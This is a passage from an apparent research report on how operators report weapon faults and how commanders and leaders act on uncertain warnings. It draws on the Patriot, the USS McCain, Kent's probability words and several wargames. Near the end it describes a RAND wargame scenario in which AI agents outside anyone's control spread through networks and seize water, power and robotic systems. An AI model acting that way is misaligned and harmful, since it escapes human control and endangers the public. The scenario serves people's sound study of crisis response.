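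| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time | Shift in the area searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours of running, the target would fall outside the area the radar was searching. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

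The Army learned of the drift two weeks before the attack. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots, fearing they might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it told users that "very long run times" could affect targeting and that new software was coming. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

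Ding writes that the Army did not prioritize the correction because specialists doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long. Army officials told GAO that it took time to arrange air and ground transport during a war. Both may be true, but the crew would not have needed the new software if they had known how often to turn the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

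The message of 21 February did not tell operators how long they could safely run a battery. Israeli data showed that the search area shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate, it would shift by 50 percent after 20 hours, and Patriot could no longer track a Scud. GAO found that officials had not used the data to calculate this limit because they presumed nobody would run a battery that long. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have been shorter than the warning they sent. This battery never fired at the Scud, though it might have missed even if it had tracked the missile.

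The Dhahran case only partly fits Ding's theory. Engineers received users' data in time to change the software, and did so within five days. But Ding is right about the distance between the people who built Patriot and the people who ran it. The project office did not know how long crews were leaving the system on, and the crews did not know what the office meant by "very long".

### When operators cope with a fault

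A fault can also stay hidden because crews find a way around it. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. Navy operators told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screens of the ship's navigation system to avoid moving the rudder by accident. They also ignored fault notices because the display was hard to interpret. The captain had become used to running the system in a backup mode that removed some of its safeguards.

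Each of these habits made sense to a crew that had to get through its watch, but together they may have made the system look more usable to people ashore than it was. After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It could have learned this by asking them before it bought touch screens. The case fits poorly with high reliability theory, which values experienced operators who depart from procedure when they see a need. Ding points out that here the departure made an accident more likely.

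He contrasts the McCain with software that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the program, engineers at Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, fixed it within 12 hours. They had built the program in short cycles with regular comments from users, and liaison officers passed on what the planners needed.

Ding cautions that this example covers only one mission, with less at stake than a decision to fire. He also says that all his cases are American because he had access to American archives and officials. He compares three accidents with one success, so his cases can't show how often waterfall software works safely or how often software built in short cycles fails.

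The sailors' written warning about the drone boats in 2025 suggests that the problem can persist even when operators and engineers work side by side. Rapid development gives operators more chances to report faults, but they also have to learn each new version.

### Why people keep bad news to themselves

These theories are about organisations and don't explain why one person decides to say nothing. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser began testing this in 1970. In their original experiment, students learned that another participant had a telephone message to call home about either good or bad news. The students were less likely to mention what kind of news it was when it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance the "mum effect".

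A student who left out the bad part could still tell the other person to call home. Similarly, an operator might ask the watch officer to "take a look at boat three", which is accurate but gives the commander no reason to hurry.

The experiment differed from reporting a fault on a warship in several ways. The students had not caused the bad news, the recipient was a stranger rather than a superior, and the message concerned a family rather than a machine. Fear of blame would probably make an operator more reluctant than the students were, while a duty to report should make silence harder to justify. The experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

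In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015), two retired Army officers at the US Army War College, examined how units coped with more compulsory tasks than they could complete. A 2002 War College study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers and some civilians, including captains at two training bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

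Commanders could not do every task required of them, and they seldom felt able to report the ones they had missed. According to Wong and Gerras, they chose which tasks to do properly and which only to report as done. Officers who had signed many of these false reports became "ethically numb" and no longer regarded them as lies.

The study gives no reliable estimate of how common this was, because the officers were not a random sample. The false reports also concerned matters such as compulsory training, not weapon faults, and an officer who exaggerates attendance at a training course may still report problems with a missile system accurately. Wong and Gerras acknowledge in *Lying to Ourselves, Part Three* that the habit may be as old as the Army and exist in most large bureaucracies.

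Still, the pressure Wong and Gerras describe could easily affect equipment reports. The rule requiring fully working IFF in the Gettysburg's strike group was sensible, but a crew that cannot meet such a rule must either admit the ship is falling short or reset the equipment and hope it works. Nothing published about the Gettysburg shows that anyone falsified a report. Wong and Gerras recommend that senior leaders impose fewer requirements and sometimes accept a report of 85 percent compliance. This would make it less risky for a captain to report that the IFF works most of the time.

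### Are warnings getting through now?

Operational testing, in which ordinary sailors use a ship under realistic conditions, should reveal faults that designers missed. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), the Navy often tests ships too late to change much. By the time it expects to finish the first round on the lead Columbia-class submarine, the Navy plans to have more than half of the class on contract and several more boats under construction. Crews may first learn of a ship's limitations during an exercise or a deployment.

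Navy test officials told GAO that their older practices could show that a ship met specifications written years earlier without showing that it met the fleet's needs. Officials from the commands that train and equip crews said they had little part in planning the tests. Jaffe described a similar problem at RCA half a century ago. GAO reviewed nine programmes, all for crewed ships, so its findings may not apply to drone boats, which the Navy buys much faster.

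GAO recommended that the Navy ensure fleet representatives consistently take part in test planning. The Navy disagreed. Officials from its test force and headquarters had told GAO that they already represented the people who use the ships. The Navy said the next edition of its testing manual would recommend inviting fleet representatives, which would still let each programme office choose not to invite them.

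One warning in GAO's report concerns the Paul F. Foster, a former destroyer nearly 50 years old that the Navy steers by remote control. It sails without a crew so that the Navy can test defences against missiles at close range. Maintenance officials described persistent communication errors between the control console and the steering, during which operators partly lose control of the ship. A member of the contractor's crew questioned whether the ship could operate safely. Navy inspectors had reported critical safety problems in 2017, and by 2022 the Navy had done much to address them. But it chose not to take the ship out of service for maintenance between 2018 and 2022, because several delayed programmes needed it for tests.

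In this case the people in charge heard the warnings and decided the schedule mattered more. A Navy official told GAO that the service planned to upgrade the console and had procedures for retaking control before the ship endangered anyone.

Faults can also reach the secretary of defense and Congress through the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office approves test plans and reports the results to them. This route matters because the programme manager, who pays for most of the testing, also has to keep the ship on time and within budget. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant work and the change would save more than $300 million a year. If he is right, the office may lose little, but if not, it will be less able to notice a problem that a programme manager has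 chosen not to emphasise.

A warning about another new system did reach senior officials in September 2025. A memo from the Army's chief technology officer rated a prototype command network, which Anduril was building with Palantir and other companies, as "very high risk". The Army could not control which users saw what, see what they were doing, or verify that the software was secure. A commander could act on each of these problems, for instance by keeping sensitive data off the network until engineers had added access controls. The warning did not have to pass through several layers of command, because the chief technology officer's job included deciding whether the network was safe enough to use.

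After the press obtained the memo in October, the Army's chief information officer said that the review had helped the service find and reduce weaknesses, as intended. Anduril said that the memo described an outdated version of the network, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

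## How do commanders understand words such as "likely" and "possibly"?

Words for probability can be as unhelpful as the phrase "very long run times" in the Army's warning to Patriot crews. A commander who hears that the other five patrol boats are "likely" to share a software fault has to guess what odds the operator means, and the operator may never learn what the commander guessed. Most research on such words concerns written intelligence reports, whose writers have far more time to choose their words than operators do.

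In March 1951, the office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then put the same question to the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

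Kent and a colleague made a chart matching phrases to percentages. They first tried eleven levels of probability, but settled on five because the evidence could not support finer distinctions. They reserved "possible" for anything that was neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct". By that rule, the officer on the Vincennes who reported "possible comair" would have meant that he could not give odds. In ordinary speech "possible" often suggests a low chance, and Captain Rogers may have heard it that way.

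Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that his definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also said, and Kent admitted, that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully an analyst chose the words.

### Scales that attach numbers to words

Intelligence agencies have since adopted scales much like Kent's. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and NATO's is in its 2016 intelligence doctrine.

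| United States | United Kingdom (approximate) | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | No separate term |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
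| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more | No separate term |

Allies can therefore describe the same odds in different words. In the earlier example of a boat that ignored a stop command, there was about a 58% chance that the cause could spread to the other five boats. An American or British analyst would call that "likely", while an analyst using NATO's scale would call it an "even chance". At 85%, the NATO analyst would say "likely" and the American "very likely".

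None of the scales defines "possibly" on its own. The British "realistic possibility" is just the kind of phrase that Kent wanted to abolish.

### How well do people agree on the words?

The CIA published a survey by David Wark directly after Kent's article. Analysts and policy officers gave the odds they attached to common expressions, and Wark counted how many answers fell within ten percentage points of the most frequent one.

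| Expression | Most frequent answer, analysts | Analysts within 10 points | Most frequent answer, policy officers | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 90% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% | No figure | No figure |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Apparently | 70% | 58% | No figure | No figure |
| Could | 50% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
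| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

"Likely" was among the clearer words, although ten points either way still leaves a range from 60% to 80%. "Possibly", "could" and "apparently" were much less clear, and an operator who doesn't yet know the cause of a fault could easily use any of them. Kent also complained that "apparently" hides who holds the opinion and why. If a watch officer says the boat has "apparently" lost its link, the commander can't tell whether the operator saw a frozen screen or somebody in the room suggested it.

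Commanders may misread these words even when an official scale defines them, because they may not consult it. Wintle and colleagues tested this on 924 people, using the ICD 203 scale. One group read reports with the percentages in brackets after each phrase, a second could click to open a table, a third could hover over a phrase to see its percentages, and a fourth had no guide. People who saw the percentages in brackets matched the official meaning about two-thirds of the time, compared with about a third for those with no guide. The table and the hover text helped little.

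Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, thought Wintle and colleagues had measured agreement too harshly. But their own analysis of the data still supported the main conclusion that the agencies' current methods fail to give writers and readers a shared understanding of the words.

A better scale for defining these words may help commanders understand them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from what people already meant by each phrase. In their most effective method, people rated how well various percentages fit a phrase. Readers understood the resulting scales better than those that American and British intelligence used at the time. The British government says it also used academic research to bring its current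 ranges close to an average reader's understanding.

### One word, two decisions

Suppose the five remaining patrol boats are guarding a convoy, and recalling them would leave it exposed. Two commanders agree that, on an arbitrary scale, recalling the boats would do 7 units of harm. They also agree that leaving the boats at sea would do none if they don't have the stray boat's fault and 10 if they do. If *p* is the chance that they have it, the expected harm of leaving them at sea is 10 × *p*, so both commanders would recall the boats if *p* were above 70%.

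The operator says it is "likely" that the other boats have the same fault. The first commander learned the NATO scale, takes the middle of its range for "likely" (75%), and recalls the boats. The second learned the American scale, takes the middle of that range (67.5%), and leaves them at sea. The two commanders are equally willing to take risks, and each has understood the word correctly by their own scale.

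Which commander is wrong depends on what the operator meant. If the operator meant 60%, leaving the boats at sea has an expected loss of 6, so the first commander was wrong to recall them at an expected loss of 7. If the operator meant 78%, leaving them at sea has an expected loss of 7.8, so the second commander should have recalled them. Either mistake is small because both readings were close to the threshold. A vaguer phrase could do more harm. Kent's colleagues took "serious possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%, which would put the expected loss from leaving the boats at sea anywhere from 2 to 8.

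The threshold would often be much lower. If a stray boat could hit a ferry, a commander might recall the others at a 10% chance of a shared fault. "Likely" would then lead both commanders to the same decision, and "unlikely" would be the dangerous word. On the American scale it covers 20% to 45%, at least twice the threshold, but it sounds like a reason to carry on. Kent warned that if an estimate called it "unlikely" that Fidel Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still about a one-in-four chance that he would try.

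### Probability and confidence in the evidence

Two operators can give the same probability from very different amounts of evidence. Suppose restarting one type of boat failed to clear a fault in 2 of 5 attempts, and restarting another type failed in 40 of 100. A simple estimate of the chance of failure is 40% for both. One more failure would raise the first figure to 50% (3 of 6) but the second only to about 41% (41 of 101). Intelligence analysts would say they have less confidence in the first estimate, and a commander would learn more from another attempt on that type of boat.

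*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could change the estimate. The third is probably the most useful in an emergency. If an operator reports that the fault is probably in the software but that a radar reading due in thirty seconds could change that assessment, the commander has a reason to wait for the reading.

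Intelligence agencies have found it hard to keep confidence separate from likelihood. ODNI tells analysts never to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper written five years before its release, reported that the confusion had continued and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" confidence by default. It gave the example of a low-confidence judgment that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, which is nonsensical because weak evidence cannot justify near certainty.

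American intelligence analysts receive annual training in these standards. An operator and a watch officer without it are unlikely to do better with a phrase such as "low confidence". If the operator said "I'm going by one screen", which takes about as long to say, the commander would know what the estimate was based on.

### Would numbers be better?

A percentage would have let both commanders compare the operator's estimate directly with their threshold. It can also express finer differences than a word can. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to the broad categories that such words cover. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so at least some of the finer distinctions reflected real knowledge.

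The usual objection to percentages is false precision. The British government prefers words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more exact than it is. In 1976 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines. It dropped the trial, and by 2015 it was telling analysts that it did not condone percentages for likelihood. A former analyst argued in The Cipher Brief that demanding exact figures makes analysis less accurate, and that analysts are more willing to commit to a judgment when the ranges are broad.

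#### What numbers did to decisions

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested these worries on 407 national security officials, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people from an online panel. In the first experiment, participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, with the risks given in words for some and in percentages for others. They rated their support for each plan, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

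Percentages did not make people more willing to act, as they should have if numbers create false certainty. The online participants were less willing to act in all three scenarios when they saw percentages. Among the 208 officials who judged all three, percentages made no significant difference overall. They significantly lowered support in only one of nine versions, a hostage rescue with middling odds, and that result could have been chance. But among another 199 officials who read only that version, average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is fairly good for the hostage rescue and weak for the other decisions.

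The experiment does not show why percentages had this effect, but one plausible reason is that people can multiply them. The hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at the site, and if they were there, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. Both phrases sound encouraging, but the chance of success was only 52% (0.65 × 0.8). A commander might similarly overestimate the chance of getting a boat back on hearing that it will likely accept a restart and, if it does, will very likely return.

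#### What numbers did to estimates

The second experiment was less favourable to numbers. Officials and online participants answered 35 questions, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. The researchers compared their accuracy using the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. Compared with a moderate answer, an extreme one improves the score slightly if it is right but worsens it much more if it is wrong. Someone who says 90% instead of 70% scores 0.01 instead of 0.09 if the statement is true, but 0.81 instead of 0.49 if it is false.

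Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used words, mainly because they gave more extreme answers than their knowledge justified. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers converted phrases into numbers, since two other conversions reduced it to 6% and 8%. Most of the gap came from the weakest estimators. Among officials who scored better than the median, scores did not differ significantly between words and percentages.

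So a percentage may help the commander while encouraging the operator to sound too sure. Training could reduce this overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied the probability judgments of 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved those judgments. Such training would fit into the briefing before a watch, though the benefit might not last under the stress of an emergency.

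#### No time and no track record

Lack of time is a weak objection to using numbers, because "seventy percent" takes hardly longer to say than "probably". Working out a justified figure takes time, but an operator who says "probably" without thinking about the odds is also guessing.

A better objection is that a new boat, or an old one with new software, may have almost no track record from which to work out a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser hold that a person always has a coherent basis for putting a number on a belief, however subjective. Kent thought that some estimates were impossible to make, and wanted analysts in those cases to say "possible" without adding a likelihood.

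Kent's answer seems more honest, but it leaves the commander to make an estimate that the operator is better placed to make. A wide range might satisfy both sides. An operator who reports "somewhere between 30% and 70%" admits to knowing little, but still gives a commander with a 10% threshold enough information to recall the boats. A commander with a 70% threshold would have reason to leave them at sea while someone looks for more evidence.

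### Probabilities on a screen

Software can also estimate probabilities and show them to the operator. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes experiments with aided target recognition, in which a program suggests what a detected object is. A simulated battle supplied the common operational picture, a shared map of friendly and enemy units. One design printed the program's uncertainty on a label beside each target, while the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to read the details. The researchers paused the battle at decision points to check how well users understood the situation.

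Users understood best with the labels, which they could read without doing anything. This fits Wintle and colleagues' experiment, where percentages helped when they were in the text but not when readers had to hover to see them. The sample in the label study was small and the researchers compared only two designs, so the result supports putting the number in plain view more than it supports any particular label.

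A program that learned to recognise boats in clear weather might still display 90% confidence in fog, when it deserves far less trust. Hughes, Carter and colleagues conclude in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* that AI can find patterns in intelligence that analysts would miss, but also worsens uncertainties already present in the analysts' work. An operator who repeats the program's 90% should say that it came from the program, as with Patriot's classification of the Tornado.

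### From written estimates to voice calls

In nearly all of these studies, people were reading, often about foreign policy, and did not have to make an urgent decision such as how to defend a harbour. None of the experiments had an operator describe a faulty machine to a commander over a voice circuit.

People probably disagree about these words in spoken reports too, since they use the same vocabulary on the telephone. The disagreement may be worse in a voice report, because the listener has no table of definitions to consult. Dhami (2018) warns that errors can compound when intelligence agencies build on one another's reports. The same could happen within a minute if the operator says "likely", the watch officer passes on "possibly" and the commander takes that to mean "probably not". But a commander on a voice circuit can ask "what odds?" and get an answer at once, whereas Kent's reader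 at the State Department asked only by chance, several days after the estimate appeared.

The finding that numbers make people more cautious is less certain to apply here. For the officials in the hostage scenario, caution meant holding back from the raid and waiting for more information. When a boat is eleven minutes from a fishing harbour, waiting could be the riskier choice. Nobody knows whether a percentage would make a commander slower to act or quicker to warn the harbour.

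Overconfidence seems more likely to carry over to operators. Thirty of the 35 questions in the second experiment were about things that were already true or false, just as a software fault is already present or absent. An operator responding to an alarm has less time than the participants did to doubt the first explanation that comes to mind. A commander who hears "ninety percent" should still ask what the operator has seen.

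## What do leaders decide when told that a weapon did not perform as intended?

If an autonomous boat killed people aboard a foreign vessel, the most important decisions would soon pass from its commander to national leaders, who are even further from the operator's screen. Such decisions are rare and governments keep many of the records secret, so researchers study them with wargames, structured simulations in which people make the decisions. In an experimental wargame, groups receive different versions of the scenario so that researchers can compare their choices. Researchers at Stanford University ran the experimental wargame whose scenario comes closest to a report of a malfunction.

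### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people from the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played the deputies of the US National Security Council, who prepare the president's choices in a crisis. The roles included the deputy secretary of defense, the deputy secretary of state and the commander of US forces in the region.

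The fictional crisis takes place in 2026. The United States announces new missiles for Taiwan, China practises an invasion, and an American carrier strike group sails to the area. Chinese maritime militia vessels crowd the American ships, and their crews fire light weapons at an American helicopter without hurting anyone. The strike group's commander asks permission to use a new AI-enabled defence system, which links the ships' weapons, distinguishes friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It can fire on its own or leave the final decision to a person. The teams learned that the system had passed all its tests and was 25–30% more effective when fully autonomous, but that nobody had used it in a crisis.

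In the first move, the teams recommended rules for opening fire. They could let the system choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person fired, leave both to people, or hold fire under various conditions. The president had told them, in order of priority, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

The researchers randomly varied the weapon's test record and its crew's training. Some teams read that the weapon had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, and others read 95–99%. Some read that the crew had trained thoroughly in conditions like the present ones, and others read that only part of the crew had any hands-on training.

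In the second move, the president authorised the weapon regardless of what the team had recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer in the network fired on militia vessels, causing significant casualties. Chinese social media users called for the United States to be punished, while America's allies waited to see what it would do.

The third random difference was China's posture. Some teams received intelligence that China's leader thought the time was right to take Taiwan, and learned that China was claiming control of the surrounding sea and airspace. The others learned that China had condemned the Americans and announced military exercises, but had also called for calm and withdrawn its militia from around the strike group. Each team then wrote a plan and chose responses from a list ranging from diplomacy to invasion.

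#### What made a difference

China's posture affected the teams' choices. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

The result for accuracy is surprising because the two weapons were so different. Out of 300 vessels, the worse one would assess 45 to 90 incorrectly and the better one 3 to 15. Teams that left the final decision to a person may have felt reasonably safe with either weapon, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. If the 48 teams were split evenly between the two accuracy levels and half of one group chose a particular rule, the share in the other group would have to be about 28 percentage points higher or lower for the difference to be statistically significant.

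The researchers also assigned accuracy and training for the first move, so this result is mainly about what teams recommended before anyone had died. It doesn't show that leaders would ignore a weapon's test record when deciding how to respond to a misfire.

The teams were sensible to respond to China's posture, since a government that wants a war will treat a misfire very differently from one that doesn't. But leaders watching the other side may neglect questions about the machine, such as whether it could fire again. The list of responses in the second move had no box for switching the weapon off. A team could include that in its written plan, but the ticked boxes don't show how many teams thought of it.

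#### Did cautious teams stay cautious?

Lamparth and colleagues classified each action as aggressive or de-escalatory and compared the two moves. Teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second with probability 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.00). For teams that de-escalated first, the probability of later aggression was 0.65 (0.50 to 0.78). These teams were therefore less likely to act aggressively after the misfire, but most of them still did.

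In the second move, "aggressive" actions include deterring, defending, gathering intelligence and spreading information, as well as attacking. A team that opened talks, collected intelligence about China and told its forces to defend themselves would have selected two aggressive actions and one de-escalatory one. The figure of 0.65 therefore does not mean that about two-thirds of the cautious teams wanted to attack China. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective, and they use it only to compare groups of players.

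The two lists also differ in how many options count as de-escalatory: three of seven in the first move, but only two of 14 (diplomacy and economic incentives) in the second. A team choosing options at random would therefore look more aggressive in the second move. And because every team experienced the misfire, there is no comparison group to show whether it made anyone more aggressive.

The same 2024 study also ran simulated teams with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The rate at which these teams chose an action was close to the experts' rate for 9 to 16 of the 21 actions.

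#### Every team knew that the weapon had failed

Lamparth and colleagues told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended, so no team had to work out whether it had malfunctioned. This is the most important limit on what we can learn from the game about operators' reports. In the printed briefing for the second move, they wrote only that a destroyer in the AI-enabled network had opened fire, so the teams may have heard about the failure from the people running the game.

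A real first report would probably be less clear. Leaders might learn only that the destroyer had fired, not whether something had gone wrong or the boats were attacking. An attack is a serious possibility in this scenario because militia crews had already shot at a helicopter. Leaders who believe the software failed have good reason to apologise and switch it off, but if the boats were attacking, switching it off could get Americans killed.

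The teams also had far more time than a commander at sea, since they were planning for the following week. Their choices are better evidence of how national leaders decide once they know the basic facts than of how anyone decides in the first few minutes.

### When machines respond to machines

A fast autonomous system could respond to a misfire before either side's leaders had heard about it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect non-nuclear crises and wars. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended.

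This suggests that the Stanford scenario may be optimistic in having only one weapon fire before people decide what to do. If the other side's ships could return fire automatically, the first report to reach a commander might describe a battle. The operator would have to say who fired first as well as what went wrong, and each side would probably have sensor data that the other lacked.

Players in RAND's game also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. If armed forces did this in a real crisis, an accidental change of mode could look like a deliberate threat. The towing captain in June 2025 knew something was wrong when the drone boat accelerated, but a foreign commander watching a similar boat would have less reason to assume it was an accident.

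RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. But it called its work exploratory and recommended more wargames with other scenarios. Its result makes it plausible that the speed of autonomous systems can lead to escalation, without establishing how often this would happen or whether the players would have avoided escalation with slower systems.

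### When nobody is aboard

Leaders may respond more calmly to bad news about a machine if none of their own people were in it. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested this by comparing responses to the loss of a drone and of a crewed aircraft.

He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four Americans aboard had died.

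None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border, and one of their officers joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. "The gloves are off," said an officer on one of these teams. Two of the three would also have sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

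Seven teams are too few for a precise estimate, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split is hard to dismiss as luck. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers using a similar scenario. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even one whose pilot was captured or rescued. Having a person aboard therefore seems to matter even if nobody dies.

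These results are encouraging for cases where a drone disappears and its operator doesn't know why. Leaders who feel little pressure to retaliate can wait for a better explanation, and a protest based on a mistaken report is much easier to take back than an airstrike. But Lin-Greenberg's teams knew who had shot the aircraft down, so they did not have to consider whether a broken engine had caused the crash.

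The same results are less encouraging about a misfire like the one in the Stanford game, because an uncrewed weapon can still kill people on the other side. Like the teams that lost a crew, Chinese leaders in that scenario would be responding to the deaths of their own people, and they might not care that a machine had chosen the target.

### When leaders doubt their own systems

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that many arguments about AI and war assume that uncertainty makes escalation more likely. A leader who fears that an important weapon may soon stop working might use it while it still works. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested this idea in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with a much larger wargame, which 580 players in 115 teams had completed by 2020. Most players were senior professionals, and 71% were American.

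Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising and takes over the disputed region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The researchers varied what teams knew about the security of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that leaders use to control nuclear forces. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its weapons. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour could probably do the same to them. Others had both or neither.

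| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Teams that doubted their own network did not rush to use their weapons. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. Teams with a cyber exploit they trusted were more aggressive. In the second scenario, more than four-fifths of the teams with an exploit used it, and Schneider and colleagues found that many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

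Only about five of the 24 teams with just the exploit used nuclear weapons, as did three of the 26 with both. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance. None of the 47 teams without an exploit used nuclear weapons, which is harder to attribute to chance.

This gives commanders a reason to report bad news frankly. Leaders who hear that a weapon may not work could become more careful with it, while a report that overstates its reliability could make them bolder. The evidence is indirect, however, because the players learned about a weakness that an enemy might exploit, before anything had gone wrong.

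Some teams responded to their doubts by giving launch authority to officers further down the chain of command or to an automated system, so that they could still retaliate if the network failed. This could make a later malfunction far more dangerous. One team authorised its lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the network. A commander under that order who mistook a software fault for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

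*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a related danger for the attacker. A state that blinds its opponent's networks might trigger a "dead hand", an automated nuclear launch system like one the Soviet Union built.

### Malfunction, attack or loss of control?

A more recent RAND exercise does give players an event whose cause they don't know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, each with different participants. Exercises in this series last two hours and have 10 to 16 players. In these four runs, the players took the roles of the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

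In the first turn, the United States suffers a massive cyberattack, and its government struggles to find out who is responsible. About a week later in the game, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer networks around the world, and nobody knows their goals. They have also taken over some physical systems, including robots, drones, and the controls for water and power supplies.

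The players favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so many wanted a quick way to identify the attacker. They also recognised that the government would need information from the people who owned or ran the affected networks. Even players at the top of government relied on these people, much as a commander relies on an operator.

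#### How much is it worth to know the cause?

Suppose a weapon has fired without orders, and leaders must decide whether to act immediately or wait for an explanation. They put the chance of a malfunction at 50%, an enemy takeover at 30% and an AI system acting outside anyone's control at 20%. Each cause requires a different response, and choosing the wrong one does 10 units of harm. If they act immediately on the most likely cause, they have a 50% chance of being wrong, so the expected harm is 5 units.

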